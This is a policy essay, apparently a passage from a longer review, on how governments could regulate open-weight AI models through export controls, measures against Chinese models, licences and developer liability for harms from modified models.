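CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called open release a potential "escape hatch". Under the rule, if a foreign company trained a model on American chips, the weights fell under American controls unless the company published them, which gave it a reason to publish. There was hardly time to see whether companies would respond this way. The law firm Steptoe describes the rule as retired, and the policy analyst Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the Trump administration was not enforcing the controls on models when it wrote to Anthropic in June 2026.

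That letter used a different power. Harvard Law Review explains that it was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that a particular product needs a licence. The government could try to send such a notice to an American developer that was about to publish a model. The developer would probably argue that the rules exempt publication, and a court would have to decide. Once the weights were published, the notice could control only the developer's future products.

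An article in Just Security argues against blanket export controls on open models. Developers would have to check every user's identity, which would end open access, and the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. The article instead supports deciding model by model. That seems right for such a blunt tool, but someone would still have to test each model before its release, and the federal review currently exempts open-weight developers from that testing.

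### The debate over Chinese models

By the summer of 2026 most of the strongest open-weight models came from China, beyond the reach of an American duty to test before release. The administration therefore considered acting on the companies that supply or use them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists several options that officials had weighed since 2025:

- An executive order would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach that resulted.
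- The Entity List could cut Chinese developers off from American technology.
- Supply-chain rules could keep their models out of some American products.
- Security agencies could advise businesses against using them.

The first of these would make an intermediary legally responsible for a model it did not train. American cloud companies are easy to find and have a lot to lose, so many would either test Chinese models thoroughly or stop offering them. The rule would not affect copies on private machines.

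Open-weight developers and their allies opposed the idea of a ban in July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier said that one in four tokens generated came from an open model, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). If that is right, a sudden ban would disrupt a lot of ordinary business.

The dispute was only partly about safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP", and the policy writer Dean Ball attributed China's open releases partly to its usual strategy of aggressive exports. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that if free models take customers from expensive ones, that is competition. It accepts that a complaint about dumping is more plausible, but calls this a trade argument. The distinction matters for the design of a rule because a trade measure would restrict a harmless Chinese model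 but not a dangerous American one.

MacCarthy opposes banning open models as a class but would ban any model, from any country, that failed a safety assessment. He answers the objection that criminals would get the weights anyway by arguing that most people need a site such as Hugging Face to download a model or a cloud company to run it, and that American law can reach both. He also argues that a ban would drive the model underground, where ordinary companies would not use it. This argument is stronger for a model that needs a data centre than for one that can run on a laptop.

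MacCarthy is less convincing when he answers critics who say it is useless to require safeguards that anyone can strip out. He replies that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too. That is true, but a hosted provider may notice and cut them off. A better answer is that an assessment before release can lead a developer to filter its training data or keep the weights private, and nobody can undo either measure by fine-tuning the model to stop refusing.

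The federal review excluded open models, which left the question of Chinese competition unresolved. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that officials appeared to worry less about that competition than about a few closed developers dominating the market.

### China's position

A Chinese rule would bind the developers that American and European regulators find hardest to reach. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) is sure that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. This implies that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 too dangerous to release.

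Webster thinks the Chinese government wants both openness and control in AI and has not decided how to balance them. He disagrees with the many observers who took a July 2026 speech by Xi Jinping as an endorsement of open weights because it called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". The phrase goes back to a 2017 government plan that predates today's language models, and Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Xi ended the speech by calling for better measures against loss of control.

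China's existing rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues note that the rules deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with dangerous abilities that appear in advanced models. The rules also regulate services offered to the public in China, so they do not cover a foreigner who downloads a Chinese model and runs it in another country.

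Webster says openness has brought China worldwide use of its technology, attention and investment for its start-ups, and pressure on the high prices of American companies. Some observers expect the government to stop open releases when the models start to help dissidents. Webster doubts it, because people in China must pass identity checks to get online and reach an audience, and a large model needs expensive hardware. A threat to China's own computer networks seems a more likely trigger. The researcher Mark Witzke similarly told the South China Morning Post that China may conclude open models are too dangerous to publish when they approach the hacking and biological risks of Anthropic's Mythos (Shen, 2026).

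In October 2026 China drafted export controls on AI hacking tools. Such controls are easiest to apply when a company sells a product to a known foreign buyer. For open weights, they would have to apply before the upload, because a file on a public site is immediately available abroad. Officials would also need to decide when a general model counts as a hacking tool. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, can write working exploits, but most people use such models for other things. The controls would miss China's most popular releases unless officials defined hacking tools broadly, and a broad definition would end those releases.

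### Licences

A licence is the only rule passed on with the weights to the person who runs them. It can forbid particular uses, require anyone who passes the model on to include the same terms, and end the permission of someone who breaks them. To enforce it, the developer must sue in a court that has power over the person who broke the terms. Once the weights are public, the developer can seldom discover a breach or identify who committed it.

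It is unclear what legal claim a developer would have against a user who breaks a model's licence. Copyright protects works that people create, and US law has not yet settled whether model weights, which are numbers produced by automated training, qualify. If they do, a user who breaks the licence may be infringing copyright, even if they got the model from someone other than the developer. If they don't, the licence is only a contract and may not bind people who never agreed to it, which would often include those who get an altered model from a third-party site.

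Licences do influence large companies, because they have lawyers who read the terms, customers who ask about them and assets worth suing for. Z.ai targets this group by requiring a security review for businesses above $10 billion. A bank will probably comply, unlike the Chinese military researchers who allegedly ignored Meta's ban on military use.

Developers also have little reason to sue over misuse, because a case would publicise the harm their model had done. A regulator could make licences more useful by requiring hosting sites to remove models that break their original terms, so that developers do not need to find each user. This would not affect the many models under MIT and Apache licences, which contain no terms against misuse.

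### Liability for foreseeable modification

When users are hard to find and modifiers are often anonymous, the party that remains is the developer. The argument for holding it liable runs as follows:

1. A developer that publishes weights knows that some people will remove the safeguards and that some of those will try to do harm.
2. It can reduce the danger beforehand, by filtering data, testing for tampering, releasing in stages or keeping the weights private.
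3. Victims can do much less to protect themselves, and the attacker usually cannot pay them.
4. A developer that doesn't have to pay for such harm will spend too little on preventing it.
5. So it should pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented.

American negligence law already has a way to decide what reasonable care means. In a case of 1947, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. If K is the cost of the precaution, H the size of the harm and Δp the amount by which the precaution lowers its probability, leaving it out is negligent when:

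K < Δp × H

Suppose a training run costs $100 million. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering took 0.83% as much computing as training, so the filter would cost about $830,000. If it lowers the chance of a $2 billion biological disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%, it saves an expected $2 million, and a developer that skipped it was negligent. Filtering out hacking material has worked less well. If it lowers the chance of a $2 billion cyberattack by only 0.02 percentage points, it saves an expected $400,000, and the developer may leave it out. The harms and probabilities here are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A court would also have to count what the model's legitimate users lose because of filtering.

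Causation is the hardest part for a victim to prove. The attacker's crime comes between the model's release and the harm, and courts often hold that someone else's crime breaks the chain of causation. They make an exception when the conduct was careless because it risked that very crime, as when a landlord leaves a broken lock on the door of a building with frequent burglaries. Publishing a model with well-known weaknesses could fit the exception. But the developer can argue that the attacker would otherwise have used a rival's model. If every developer can make this marginal-risk argument, a victim may be unable to recover damages from any of them.

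California came close to adopting a duty of this kind. SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against critical harms, including harms from modified versions. Developers would have had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, which was a realistic limit for open weights. Someone who fine-tuned a model would have become its developer if the work took more than $10 million and 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Otherwise, the company that trained the model would have remained responsible, leaving no gap between the two, unlike the one-third guideline.

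The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving negligence. If an attack using an altered model shut down a hospital, injured patients could sue under the directive, but the hospital could not. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer, however little computing the modification used. The original developer would argue that the modification caused the defect, while the patients would argue that safeguards so easy to remove were defective from the start.

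Another obstacle is that the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion clearly protects hobbyists, but courts will have to decide whether it also protects a company that gives away model weights to attract customers to its paid service.

The main objection to liability is that it would end open release. A developer earns nothing directly from a free download, but would carry the risk from every copy for as long as people used it. In the example, even a careful developer's model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $2 billion loss. If the developer had to pay regardless of fault, its expected cost would be $2 million per model. A large company could insure against that, but a university laboratory could not. A small company would go bankrupt after a disaster, so its victims would get little compensation and the threat of liability would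 hardly change its behaviour. The public would also lose models that benefit people who never paid the developer.

This is a strong objection to liability without fault. A negligence rule is less burdensome, because a developer that took reasonable precautions owes nothing. Lawmakers could make it more predictable with a safe harbour, which would protect a developer from most claims if it filtered its data, let outsiders try to break the safeguards and published the results. But companies might then do only the listed tests, even after attackers have found better methods. Lawmakers could also limit liability to catastrophic harms, which would leave out most small models.

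Liability might also move open release abroad. American developers would stop publishing while Chinese ones carried on, and users would switch to models over which American courts have little power. An article in Just Security makes a related point about export controls, which can gain time but cannot determine who leads when open releases and the people who adapt them are spread across every continent. Much of the move has already happened without such liability, since Chinese companies publish most of the best open weights. The objection is stronger now that the alternatives are good and free, although an American rule would also affect a smaller share of the risk it is blamed for failing to control, which weakens the objection.

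MacCarthy proposes making safety rules a condition of selling or offering any model in the United States, foreign or domestic, and using access to that market as leverage in talks with China. A Chinese developer that wants American cloud companies to carry its models would then have a reason to comply, but one that only wants downloads would not. People could still download its weights from a server in another country.
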